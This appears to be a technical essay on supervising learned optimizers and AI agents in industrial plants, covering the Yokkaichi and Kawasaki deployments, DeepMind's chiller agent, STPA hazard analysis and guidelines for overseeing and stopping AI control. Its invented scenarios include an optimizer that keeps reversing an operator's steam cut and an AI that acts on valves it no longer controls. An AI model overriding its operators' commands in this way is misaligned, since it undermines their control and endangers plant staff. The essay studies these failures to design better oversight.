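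The first closed-loop run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura reports that no operator took over and that the column made no off-spec product. Over the following year, outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and the column used about 40% less steam than under manual control. A footnote in the 2023 announcement defines the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving does not apply to the whole plant. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the optimizer in March 2023. Sakura says the optimizer has run through regular shutdowns without any problem caused by its model. The plant has used more than one version of that model.

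This is good evidence that the optimizer can handle the column's ordinary disturbances, but it is weaker evidence about rare failures. If serious faults arose at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance of seeing none in four years would be $e^{-4\lambda}$, which is still 5% when $\lambda$ is 0.75, or one fault every 16 months on average. Assurance of a much lower rate has to come from elsewhere, such as interlocks that work whatever the model does.

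### Who commands the valves

The learned optimizer at Yokkaichi directly sets the positions of the two valves, whereas most learned optimizers write setpoints. There is no control loop between the model and the valves, so the model has to regulate the column as well as optimize it. The table shows how the control structure changed.

| | Manual operation | Advisory phase | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
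| Who chooses the valve positions | Operators | Operators, after seeing the model's values | The model |
| Who enters them in the DCS | Operators | Operators | The model, within rule-based limits |
| What operators can tell the model | Nothing | Nothing directly; they accept or refuse its values | Stop |
| Feedback to operators | Measurements and alarms | Measurements, alarms and proposed values | Measurements, alarms and the positions the model has set |
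| Interlocks and other safety functions | Active | Active | Active |

In closed loop, the operators monitor the column and decide whether to stop the model, instead of making a decision every 15 minutes. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say that if things go wrong they can simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation. But for these two valves, normal operation meant an operator moving them by hand. If the optimizer on the example column stopped, the steam loop would keep holding its last setpoint, whereas the valves at Yokkaichi would presumably stay where they were. A fixed valve position does not hold a level steady when the weather changes.

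### Permission to stop

During the 35-day run, operators called a production team member's mobile phone several times to ask if it was OK to stop the AI. The team member told Yokogawa that they were nervous because the AI could do things with the valves that they had not thought of. The operators had the means to stop it, but the calls suggest that they were unsure whether they had the authority or good enough grounds to do so.

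In STPA terms, the operator's possible unsafe control action is not stopping the model, or stopping it too late, while its valve moves are taking the level out of the safe range. A phone call makes a late stop more likely, and the person called may not answer or may not be able to see the screen. The test may also have added some pressure not to stop the model, because doing so would have ended a continuous run that the companies hoped to announce as a world first. None of the companies' accounts mentions such pressure, but an analyst writing loss scenarios for a trial like this should ask about it.

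Operators also need to know what counts as a reason to stop the model. A strange valve move could be an error, or it could be better than anything a person would have tried, and the staff say they have learned from some of the model's moves. Operators can't tell which it is from the valve position alone, and the level shows the effect only after a delay. Since the staff say the model works within 5% of the target level, a plant could let any operator stop it without asking once the level leaves that band. It could also let them stop the model when they cannot explain a move and the level is heading for the edge of the band. This would cause some needless stops, but each would waste only a little steam.

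The operator who takes over needs to know the two valve positions, the direction in which each valve was moving, and how fast the level is changing. The staff say a person cannot operate both valves at once, so the operator may inherit a pair of positions that worked only while the AI was adjusting both together. A handover procedure could specify a known pair of positions to move to first. Operators also need practice. They used to adjust the valves every 15 minutes, or about 96 times a day across all shifts, but someone who joined the team after 2022 may have done this very few times.

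### When the optimizer reverses an operator's change

The only override the companies describe at Yokkaichi is stopping the AI. If the operators do this before they move a valve, they and the model never command the valves at the same time. Other plants may let an operator enter a setpoint while the optimizer keeps running, and their commands can then conflict.

Suppose a field worker on the example column reports that a cooling-water pump is failing. The operator cuts the steam setpoint from 10.0 to 9.5 t/h, just after one of the optimizer's writes. The optimizer has no input for the pump's condition and still calculates that 10.0 is best, so it raises the setpoint by 0.1 t/h every five minutes, returning it to 10.0 after 25 minutes. Suppose also that the failing pump has reduced the condenser's capacity to 5.4 MW, enough for 9.7 t/h of steam. The third write, 15 minutes after the cut, then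 raises the setpoint to 9.8, and the column takes in more heat than the condenser can remove.

Each step is about 1% of the steam flow, which is too small to stand out on a trend display or set off an alarm. The operator probably believes the cut is still in effect. If the pressure then rises, the operator may blame the pump and cut the steam again, and the optimizer will reverse that cut too.

One remedy is exclusive ownership, in which the DCS accepts a setpoint from only one source at a time. When the operator enters 9.5, the DCS refuses the optimizer's steam writes until the operator hands the loop back. The optimizer has to receive a signal that it has lost the steam loop, because it still controls the pressure. Otherwise it might lower the pressure as if it could also cut the steam, and the column could flood. The operator might forget to hand the loop back, so the screen should show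 whether the operator or the optimizer owns it. If the pump were still failing, an automatic return after a fixed time would be worse than leaving the loop with the operator.

Often the operator only wants to set an upper limit. If the operator enters 9.5, the optimizer can still choose any value between that and the lower clamp. The DCS should enforce the limit itself, because a trained model that only receives it as an input may exceed it. However, old limits pile up. Someone has to review them at shift change, or the optimizer may end up with almost no range left to choose from and nobody will know why.

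While the operator owns the loop, the optimizer's internal setpoint should track the value in force. Without this setpoint tracking, it can drift upward because the optimizer's requests have no effect, much as the integral part of an ordinary loop keeps growing while an error persists. If it has drifted to 11.0 by the time the operator hands the loop back at 9.5, the column's 0.2 t/h step limit prevents a jump, but the optimizer will still raise the steam on each of its next eight writes. With tracking, the optimizer starts from 9.5 and moves only if the current measurements justify a change.

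Smooth transfer, which control engineers call bumpless transfer, means that switching between operator and optimizer does not itself change the setpoint. The setpoint can still be unsafe. The computer on the English batch reactor also held its outputs steady, which kept the cooling flow too low.

Operators should also log their reasons for overriding the optimizer. The optimizer lacked one fact about the pump, and if the operator records it, engineers can add an input or a rule. The operator should log the reason after the override, because a compulsory form beforehand would delay an urgent change.

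### Japan's guidelines on AI reliability

While the project was under way, the Japanese government's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes published its *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), which cover this kind of software. Yokogawa's Keiichiro Kobuchi, who proposed the Yokkaichi test, and Masataka Masutani, who headed production engineering at the plant's owner, had served on a committee that drew up the guidelines.

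Under the guidelines, the assessor sets a safety level for a machine-learning component by judging the worst harm that a wrong output could cause, and then how far a person can intervene before the output affects the plant. A higher level requires more careful development and testing. The table gives the main cases, leaving out one for slight injuries that people can easily avoid.

| Worst harm from a wrong output | Output acts directly | A person confirms the output | Output only informs a person |
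|---|---|---|---|
| Death, or direct damage of at least 100 million yen | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| Injuries, or at least 10 million yen | Full assessment | Full assessment | 0.2 |
| Very slight injury, or less than 10 million yen | Full assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A full assessment uses safety integrity levels, a scale from 1 to 4 for how reliably a safety function must work. The guidelines do not allow machine learning to perform any safety function at level 2 or above. Rule-based checks that limit or override the model's output can lower a rating in the table by one step if engineers have built them to functional safety standards. Interlocks independent of the model count separately. They keep the equipment safe whatever the model's output, so they can reduce the harm the assessor has to assume.

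The Fire and Disaster Management Agency included the Yokkaichi project among the worked examples it published alongside the guidelines in March 2021. In that example, the operator judges whether each output is appropriate and decides what to do, as in the advisory phase. Ten months later, the output went straight to the valves. Even if the potential harm is still slight, that change moves the model from level 0.1 to a full assessment, unless independent safety systems have already eliminated the harm. Yokogawa says JSR evaluated safety before the closed-loop run, but neither company has announced a new rating. The guidelines do not rule out closed-loop control. In another worked example, from ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, the output acts on the plant directly.

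The guidelines cover wrong outputs but not operators' procedures, so they don't address who may stop the model. They may also exclude the reversed steam cut, because the optimizer's output could have been correct given its inputs. An STPA would cover both.

### What a person can check in five minutes

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). This voluntary guidance advises owners of critical infrastructure to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, which seems to conflict with the practice at Yokkaichi.

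The agencies' reasons are that AI systems may respond too slowly for some equipment, and that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Operators also know things about the plant that the AI does not, and taking part in decisions keeps up the skills they need in an emergency. ENEOS Materials was concerned instead that manual control was a heavy workload and left room for human error. Sakura's team gave up human approval only after using it for six months, and they kept the alarms and interlocks on the principle that the model should never be the only safety barrier.

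The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because the agencies say "limit" and do not propose a ban. They suggest safety thresholds as points where a person can step in, and Yokkaichi has rule-based limits, alarms and a way to stop the AI. It also tested the model in stages and kept a manual fallback, as CISA and its partners recommend. They also advise logging the AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. On the example column, the operator could tell from such a log that the optimizer, not a colleague, had reversed their cut. The agencies argue from general risks across many industries, while ENEOS Materials has a long record on one column with a narrow task. That record supports closed-loop control for similar tasks if the independent protection is as good.

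Human approval is also hard to do well at the example column's pace. Two setpoints every five minutes add up to 288 in a 12-hour shift. If checking each pair took a minute, it would take up a fifth of the operator's time. A minute is long enough to see whether the cooling-water valve is nearly fully open or a soft sensor disagrees with the instruments, but not to work out whether 10.3 t/h is better than 10.2 or where the column will be in half an hour. The operator could approve a slow drift from 10.0 to 11.2 t/h because each step looks harmless. After hundreds of sensible proposals, the operator may also start approving them out of habit.

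Waiting for an operator's approval can be dangerous after a loss of cooling water, because the DCS has only a few minutes to cut the steam. A person's time is better spent checking how far the setpoints have moved over the past hour and whether the limits still suit the plant.

The failing pump is the best case for the agencies' advice. An operator who had just cut the steam to 9.5 would refuse a proposal of 9.6, based on information no sensor could provide. But the operator would have to refuse again every five minutes while the pump was failing, whereas an upper limit of 9.5, enforced by the DCS, would have to be entered only once.

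## The Kawasaki crude unit: knowing which variables the AI controls

When operators at Yokkaichi stop the AI, they take over both of its valves, so either the model or a person runs that part of the column. An AI at the Kawasaki refinery, near Tokyo, moves 13 valves on one unit. It might lose control of one valve and keep control of the other 12, and the operator would then have to know which one.

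### The two systems at Kawasaki

ENEOS Corporation, an oil refiner in the same group as ENEOS Materials, developed the AI with Preferred Networks. They first tried it on a butadiene extraction unit. According to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant Using AI* (2021), it ran the unit for two days, monitoring 25 factors such as temperatures and product properties and adjusting 12 valves. Continuous operation began in January 2023. By then the system used 363 sensors, monitored 13 factors and adjusted 9 valves. ENEOS (2023) reported these figures but did not explain the reduction.

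Since January 2024, a larger system has run the refinery's atmospheric distillation unit, which heats crude oil and separates it into products such as kerosene and diesel. ENEOS (2024) lists 930 sensors, 24 key factors and 13 valves. The AI has to keep the unit steady when the refinery switches crude oils or changes throughput. ENEOS says AI operation is more stable and efficient than manual operation, but gives no figure for the improvement.

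This model learns from past records, with some simulated data added, how sensor values and valve moves relate, rather than learning by trial and error as the Yokkaichi model does. It then predicts where the sensor values are heading. In one example from the two-day trial, the AI predicted that a product property would exceed its upper limit if nothing changed, and adjusted the unit to keep the property in range.

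Much less is public about the operators. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) includes the companies' worked example for Japan's AI reliability guidelines, written before deployment. In this example, the designers limit the AI's output to a range they consider safe, and the operator monitors. The AI is also supposed to signal "this is an unknown field" when the plant leaves the conditions it was trained on. *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook from Japan's industry ministry (METI), describes the aim as replacing round-the-clock human monitoring and operating decisions, which would free staff to inspect equipment. None of these documents covers partial AI control. They do not state whether an operator can take back a single valve, how the AI would get that information, what the screen would show,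 or how often operators have stepped in.

This was still the case in 2026. ENEOS's undated web page *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists both units as in regular operation. ENEOS Holdings' *The Future Pioneered by the ENEOS Group* (2026), an interview with the company's head of IT planning, presents the crude unit as a success but does not discuss its operators. The companies had planned to use the AI at other refineries, but the interview mentions automated operation only at Kawasaki.

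### 8,192 ways to share 13 valves

Mode awareness means knowing what an automatic system is doing now and what it will do next. On a unit like this one, it starts with knowing which valves the AI controls. If each valve belongs to either the AI or the operator, there are

$$2^{13} = 8{,}192$$

possible allocations. A single "AI on" light is consistent with 8,191 of them.

Most of these would never occur. Only 92 allocations leave the AI with at least eleven valves: one has none missing, 13 have one missing and 78 have two missing. But if each valve were out of AI control 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would be missing for $1 - 0.99^{13}$, or 12%, of the time, which is nearly three hours a day. The 1% is an invented figure, and real faults often occur together, so valves would be missing less often but more of them would be missing at once.

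ENEOS has not published a list of the 13 valves, so the two scenarios below are also invented. Many crude columns remove part of their heat through a pumparound, a loop that draws hot liquid from the side of the column, cools it and returns it. Suppose the AI controls the pumparound valve, and the valve's position sensor starts giving impossible readings. The DCS removes the valve from AI control and leaves it 60% open. The AI still controls the other 12 valves, and the screen still shows "AI on".

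The refinery then switches to a lighter crude, which over an hour adds 3 MW to the heat that the column must shed. The condenser can remove an extra 1.5 MW, and the AI can cut 1 MW by firing the furnace less. Opening the pumparound valve would have removed another 2 MW. Without that valve, the AI can handle only the first 2.5 MW, which arrive over 50 minutes. During that time the temperatures and pressure stay close to their targets, and an operator who has watched the AI handle earlier switches will probably assume that it is handling this one. After that the condenser is at its limit, and the pressure rises.

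The operator's unsafe control action is failing to open the pumparound valve by hand, or to slow the crude switch, when the AI cannot remove enough heat. The AI's competence makes this more likely. A less capable controller would have let the temperature drift within minutes, and the operator might have looked for the reason. Another cause is that nobody took over the valve. The count of 8,192 is based on the assumption that the operator takes over any valve the AI loses, but the operator didn't know about this one.

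In the opposite case, the AI acts as if it still controls a valve that it has lost. An operator puts the pumparound loop in manual so that a field worker can inspect a pump, but the AI never receives the signal for this change. To recover more diesel, the AI raises the furnace firing by 2 MW and commands the pumparound to remove 2 MW more, which should leave the condenser's load unchanged. Only the furnace responds, so the condenser receives 2 MW of extra heat when it has room for only 1.5 MW. Here the AI takes the unsafe control action by raising the furnace firing when the pumparound cannot remove the extra heat.

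An MPC has an explicit model of what each valve does, so it can usually drop an unavailable valve and recalculate with the others. A learned optimizer that has always had 13 valves may respond badly when it has only 12. In this scenario it might keep sending commands to increase pumparound flow, because such commands nearly always worked in its training records.

Comparing the AI's predictions with measured values could reveal the problem. ENEOS (2020) expected differences between the two to give early signs of equipment faults, and a difference would also appear here as the column grew hotter than predicted. The "unknown field" signal might help too, but it could miss a case in which every reading is within its usual range and only the combination is new. The companies evidently expect some such misses, since their design aims to keep the rate below a certain level.

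### Evidence from cockpits and control rooms

Most of the evidence on mode awareness comes from aviation. In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), Nadine Sarter and David Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated flight with events designed to test their understanding of the flight management system, the computer that can steer an airliner along its route. The pilots could operate the system in standard situations, but the events exposed gaps in their knowledge of it and in their ability to track its status. Sarter and Woods concluded that these gaps could affect performance in unusual, urgent situations. Their later simulator study of the more automated Airbus A320, published in 2000, still found mode errors, as well as more opportunities for pilots to step in late or not at all.

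Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eye movements of twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight that included difficult events involving the automation. The pilots watched basic flight measurements such as speed and altitude far more than the indicators of what the automation was doing. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was in effect, or to notice when the automation changed modes by itself. Some looked at an indicator but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

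There are few comparable tests of refinery operators supervising an MPC or a learned optimizer. In one of the closer studies, Lee and Moray's *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (1994), people ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could switch its subsystems between manual and automatic control. They tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. The study did not test whether people notice when a subsystem's control mode changes without their input. But it suggests that an AI with a good record will get less supervision, as happens in the crude switch.

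Two studies of 20 pilots each are not enough to estimate an error rate for refinery operators. A crude column usually changes over minutes, so its operator has longer to notice a wrong mode than a pilot close to the ground. But pilots train regularly in simulators for a cockpit that is much the same across a fleet, whereas a refinery's mix of AI, MPC and manual loops may exist nowhere else. Operators also watch many more variables, for longer, with less happening. The finding most likely to apply to refineries is that people watch the process and neglect the mode indicators. During the first 50 minutes of the crude switch, the process measurements look fine and only the mode indicator could reveal the problem.

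Basic STPA would record the operator's false belief as a flaw in the process model. Megan France's MIT thesis *Engineering for Humans* (2017) extends the method to find where such a belief comes from. The analyst asks how the person chose the action, what they believed about the process's state, behaviour and surroundings, and how those beliefs formed or failed to change. France demonstrated the extension on automated parking systems, in which a driver and a computer also divide the controls.

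For the crude switch, the answers might be as follows. The operator chose to leave the valves alone because stepping in had never been necessary before. The operator knew that a lighter crude was coming, but wrongly believed that the AI still controlled all 13 valves, and so was wrong about how the column would behave. The AI did control all 13 at the start of the shift, and nothing on the screen showed that this had changed. Recording the cause as "operator error" would lead to more training, which would do little good if the operator already knew what to do when the AI lost control of a valve. A useful fix would have to change what the screen shows when that happens.

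### Wider responsibilities at Borouge

In June 2026, the control systems supplier Honeywell introduced its Experion Cognition platform with a live proof of concept at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations for Borouge* (2026) describes software agents that detect and resolve abnormal situations on the operator's behalf. Honeywell expects the agents to widen each operator's responsibilities and to let less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. Borouge International plans further demonstrations and will assess whether to extend the technology to its other plants.

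Wider responsibilities make mode awareness harder to maintain. Suppose one operator supervised three units like the one at Kawasaki, with 39 valves in all. Under the same invented 1% assumption, at least one valve would be out of AI control 32% of the time, up from 12% for one unit, and the operator would have a third as much attention for each unit. If the agents can also change which loops are in automatic, software acting in the operator's name will make some of these changes. The separate log identity that CISA and its partners recommend for AI is then especially important.

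Honeywell's case for less experienced operators has some force, because veterans are retiring and an agent that handles a common upset correctly at night is better than a tired novice who doesn't. However, the upsets an agent hands back will tend to be the ones it could not solve. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) makes the general argument that designers automate what they can and leave operators with the rest, along with less practice at it. In METI's casebook, the power company Kansai Electric says its staff still rely on veterans' know-how when something goes wrong at a power station, and it fears that skills will decline as routine work is automated. It has started adding notes on the key points of each task to its manuals. These notes may preserve what veterans know, but they can't give a novice practice in taking over a unit halfway through a crude switch.

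A plant could therefore base the number of units per operator on the worst handover it expects. For example, if two units share a cooling-water supply, one failure could make both agents return control to the operator at once. An operator who can manage three units when they are running normally may be unable to manage two that need manual control in the same ten minutes.

### Displays and modes that would help

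The "AI on" light should give way to a display of who controls each valve, placed beside the process measurements that operators already watch. In the crude switch, part of it might look like this:

| Valve | Position | AI's request | In control | Room left to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumparound | 60% (last good reading) | 75% | Nobody since 14:10, position sensor fault | Unknown |
| Furnace fuel | 48% | 48% | AI | Some |
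| Condenser cooling water | 94% | 94% | AI | Almost none |

The screen shows "Nobody" until the operator accepts control of the valve. An audible alert should sound only when control of a valve changes without the operator's command, since an alert for every change would add to the alarm floods that operators already face. The last column shows how much further the AI can adjust each variable it controls. For example, the AI still controls the cooling water but can do very little more with it.

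A forecast would give more warning. The example from the two-day trial compared the AI's forecast of what would happen if nobody acted with what happened when the AI did act. An operator could use the same comparison live, provided that the forecast accounts for which valves the AI controls at that moment. At the start of the crude switch, a forecast based on twelve valves would have shown the condenser reaching its limit in 50 minutes. Some systems show far less. The University of Tokyo's *AI Guidance in Plant Operation* (2022) describes an advisory AI that displays the next ideal setpoint in the control room without supporting evidence, although the operator has to judge whether to use it.

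Designers can also reduce the number of modes. If they sort the 13 valves into four groups and give the AI all or none of each group, the 8,192 allocations shrink to 16, few enough to test one by one in a simulator. With the pumparound and the furnace fuel in the same group, the AI could not have raised the furnace firing after the operator took over the pumparound. But one faulty sensor then returns three or four valves to the operator together, possibly in the middle of an upset, so each group needs handover rules like those for the two valves at Yokkaichi.

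A narrower remedy for the missing signal is to make linked moves conditional. The AI would send the furnace increase and the pumparound increase as a pair, and the DCS would apply the furnace increase only after confirming that the pumparound loop is in automatic and its flow has risen. This makes the paired move slightly slower. The DCS must also reject the pair if the AI's list of available valves differs from its own, and alert the operator when it does so.

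Trainers can test whether this works before an operator has to rely on it. During a simulated crude switch, they can remove one valve from the AI's control, pause the simulator ten minutes later, blank the screens and ask the operator who controls each of the 13 valves. If the operator answers "the AI" for all of them, the display failed while the condenser still had spare capacity.

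## Two chiller plants run by DeepMind's agent: errors in the learned process model

In one of the Kawasaki scenarios, the AI was wrong about which valves it controlled. Even a learned optimizer that controls everything it expects to can be wrong about what its commands do. Companies seldom publish such errors, but *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) lists many. The AI laboratory DeepMind and its parent company Google built the paper's agent, BCOOLER, and worked with Trane, which supplies building management systems, to test it on two cooling plants.

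A chiller plant cools water and pumps it through buildings to cool the air. Chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, move the heat into a second water loop, and cooling towers release it outdoors. Trane's rule-based controller normally decides which machines run and at what setpoints. The agent took over those decisions, while the lower-level control loops still held the setpoints. The building management system checked each command for safety, but these plants had no separate safety instrumented system (SIS) of the kind process plants have. The designers also allowed small violations of some limits, which is tolerable when the usual result is a slightly warm room.

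### How the agent chose setpoints

The agent's process model was an ensemble, a group of ten neural networks with the same design but different random starting points. Each network took in 50 measurements and 12 actions, such as water temperatures, flows and the number of pumps running. It predicted the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 measurements with limits would reach. The networks retrained every day. Every five minutes, the agent went through these steps:

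1. It read the 50 measurements.
2. It generated about 100,000 combinations of actions that satisfied 59 fixed constraints, most of them close to the current settings.
3. The networks predicted the power use and the 24 limited measurements for each combination.
4. The agent discarded every combination that the networks predicted would break a limit, with a margin for their disagreement.
5. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted power use, after adding a penalty for disagreement. In 5% of cases it explored, which means that it tried a promising option whose result was uncertain.
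6. It sent the chosen actions to the building management system.

One of the 12 actions, the number of chillers, followed a hand-written rule instead. A chiller may start or stop only once every two hours, so this decision needs a forecast two hours ahead, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

### Two three-month tests

One plant served a university campus, and the other a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At each site, the agent and Trane's controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months. The analysis left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The agent used about 9% less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept within the limits about as often.

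Alternating days gives a fairer comparison than the one at Yokkaichi, where the baseline was earlier manual operation. Engineers had tuned Trane's controller beforehand, so the saving at an ordinary plant might be larger. But the team kept fixing software and constraints during the tests, so the results are for an agent under close engineering supervision. The savings were also smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the machines run close to full capacity and the agent has fewer useful choices and less margin for error.

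Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, counts this work as two live experiments rather than a broad rollout. Trane has since bought BrainBox AI, whose software runs heating and cooling without a person approving each change. Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS Collaborate to Accelerate Energy Efficiency and Building Decarbonization* (2025) reports energy savings of nearly 15% at three grocery warehouses and plans for more than 30 other sites. According to The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners* (2022), former Google engineers founded Phaidra, which uses DeepMind's approach in software it sells to power plants and other industrial sites. Phaidra's *News & announcements* reports an investment round of more than $50 million in October 2025 and a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia on agents for data centres. The technology has found buyers, but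 the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (September 2026) concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms.

### A model that ignored its own actions

In early versions of the agent, the networks often predicted energy use from the measurements alone, so the prediction did not change when engineers changed an action in the input. The agent was therefore comparing 100,000 options for which the model predicted nearly the same energy use.

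The fault came from the training data. Trane's controller follows fixed rules, so many of its actions stayed the same throughout the record. Other actions may have changed only in step with the weather or the load. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons (a ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kW), but less at 800 tons. If a controller always starts the second chiller at the same load, a network cannot learn this difference from the records and can predict energy use quite well from the load alone.

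In STPA terms, the process model lacked the link between command and effect. An ordinary accuracy score would not reveal this, because the predictions were good while the old controller chose the actions. The engineers found the fault by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. They later used the same check to decide whether to release a new model. To make the networks rely more on the actions, the engineers cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50, although this sometimes made the accuracy score worse. The networks still did not learn how the condenser-water pumps affected energy use until the engineers trained them only on data from the agent's own operation. This meant giving up about ten times as much data from Trane's controller.

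The example column's optimizer could have the same flaw. If operators have always cut the steam when the cooling water warmed up, the records contain almost no hours with high steam and weak cooling, which is the context of ST-3. The networks would have to extrapolate to those conditions. Senczyszyn and colleagues warn that critical failures may lie in regions that a controller never explored in training.

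Random variation in the commands does not always fill such gaps. Rawat simulated a firm that offers discounts and must rank six pricing policies from past records. With records from a single policy that chose discounts at random, one common method produced a ranking almost unrelated to the true one (a correlation of −0.04). With records from seven past policies, the correlation rose to 0.70. The random policy had tried every discount, but it had seldom brought the market into the conditions that the best policy would create. For a process plant, this suggests that records from several operators with different habits may be more useful than a longer record from one fixed rule.

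### Constraints that nobody had written down

Facility managers find it much harder to list every rule in advance than to say whether a given situation breaks one, and the managers at these sites had never had to make such a list. Together with Trane and the engineers, they arrived at 59 constraints on actions and 24 on measurements. Some constraints contained values that a manager had picked, and one upper limit on a water temperature depended on six other quantities.

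Some combinations of constraints left the agent with no permitted action. The 59 constraints form 1,711 pairs and 32,509 sets of three that might conflict, and a conflict may appear only in certain weather or at certain loads. Engineers discovered several of these problems only because the agent generated no actions. They found others by comparing its choices with those of Trane's controller, which had sometimes taken actions that the agent's constraints ruled out. Trane and the engineers then relaxed the constraints.

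The constraint list is part of the agent's process model because it describes which plant states are acceptable. People can notice an overly tight constraint when it blocks a sensible action, but nothing similar reveals a missing one, and the agent may use the extra freedom to save energy until something goes wrong. Deriving constraints from hazards, as STPA does, is less likely to leave one out than asking people to remember every rule.

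Relaxing a constraint would also need more care in a process plant. A limit on steam flow might protect product quality or the vessel. If the list does not record which, an engineer who wants to give the optimizer a wider operating range could loosen a limit that protects the vessel. Writing the hazard in brackets after each constraint, as is usual in STPA, would help prevent this.

### Commands that local control could change

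The building management system could modify the agent's command before passing it to the equipment. Several times during the tests, engineers also improved the software that turned the agent's actions into equipment commands. After each change, the same action could have a different effect, so part of what the networks had learned was out of date.

Luo and colleagues treat the building management system as part of the environment that the agent learns about. That is reasonable while the system behaves as it did during training, but on a process plant a safeguard's corrections can then mislead the optimizer. Suppose the optimizer on the example column requests 11.2 t/h of steam on a hot day. The DCS cuts this to the moving limit of 10.3 t/h, and the pressure stays normal. If the training record contains the request instead of the setpoint in force, it will show 11.2 t/h as safe on a hot day.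 After many such days, the optimizer will predict with confidence that 11.2 t/h is safe, although the column has never run at that setpoint. If a faulty estimate of the condenser's capacity then raises the moving limit, nothing will stop the optimizer from writing 11.2 t/h. Engineers should therefore train the optimizer on the setpoint in force.

A mismatch can also arise from how designers define an action. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which a learned controller ran a heat pump in an occupied house for a month. The action in its model was an amount of electric power for heating, but the controller could only command the thermostat's setpoint, so software had to convert the power into a setpoint. The controller cut the heat pump's energy use by about 21%, though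 the occupants reported discomfort three times. Mulayim and colleagues name the mismatch between modelled and true actions as one of the method's difficulties.

Engineers could put the local control logic into the model if they know it, but manufacturers often do not make the details available, as Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*.

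### Taking the agent out of control

Trane's controller ran each plant by default. The agent could send recommendations, but the plant accepted them only after an operator flipped a switch in the building management system. Control returned automatically to Trane's controller if the agent broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. Either DeepMind's team or the building management provider could also disable the agent if its recommendations made them uncomfortable. After someone disabled the agent manually, Trane had to flip the switch again before it could resume.

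This arrangement settles the question that the Yokkaichi operators kept phoning about, because discomfort was reason enough to stop the agent. Stopping also caused little disruption, since a working controller took over at once. One weakness is that one of the automatic triggers fires only after a violation. A chiller plant can usually recover from water that is briefly too warm, but a column whose pressure has already passed a limit may leave only minutes to respond.

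Lademann and colleagues studied a different rule for returning control, in the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. A rule-based controller takes over when the temperature of a storage tank leaves its permitted range, and the learned agent resumes automatically once the temperature is back in range. On a process plant, this rule would return control to the process model that may have caused the problem, possibly several times in one night. A manual restart gives someone a reason to find out what went wrong.

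### How a search selects the model's errors

Even a model without these faults has random errors, and an optimizer is more likely to choose settings whose energy use the model underestimates. Suppose that 100 settings would all use the same amount of energy, and that the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. The optimizer picks the setting with the lowest predicted energy use, which is the one the model underestimates most. About one error in 100 is an underestimate of more than $2.3s$, and the largest underestimate among 100 settings is $2.5s$ on average. With 100,000 settings, the average is $4.4s$.

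In a plant that uses 500 kW, an $s$ of 10 kW would make the predicted power use of the chosen setting 44 kW too low, a false saving of almost 9%. This error doesn't inflate the savings in the two tests, because they come from measured energy use rather than the agent's predictions.

Real options are not all equally good, which is why an imperfect model can still save energy. If the true costs also vary normally, with standard deviation $t$, the real share of the winner's apparent advantage is on average

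$$\frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2}$$

When $t$ is three times $s$, 90% of the advantage is real, and when the two are equal, half of it is. An optimizer that has already found most of the large savings chooses between options that differ little, so a larger share of the advantage it finds will be error.

The errors are also correlated. A network gives nearly the same prediction for two settings half a degree apart, so its errors for them are nearly the same too. Suppose every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. Each error is then the sum of a part common to all options and a part specific to that option, which has standard deviation $s\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The common part shifts every prediction by the same amount, so it does not affect the choice. The correlation therefore multiplies the overstatement by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

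| Number of equal options | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5*s* | 1.1*s* | 0.5*s* |
| 100 | 2.5*s* | 1.8*s* | 0.8*s* |
| 1,000 | 3.2*s* | 2.3*s* | 1.0*s* |
| 100,000 | 4.4*s* | 3.1*s* | 1.4*s* |

Most of the agent's 100,000 candidates were close to the current settings, so their errors were probably strongly correlated, and $4.4s$ is an upper estimate. The example column's optimizer has only two setpoints and a step limit on steam, so the error it selects in a single write would be smaller. But every five minutes it can move a little further towards settings where its model is too optimistic.

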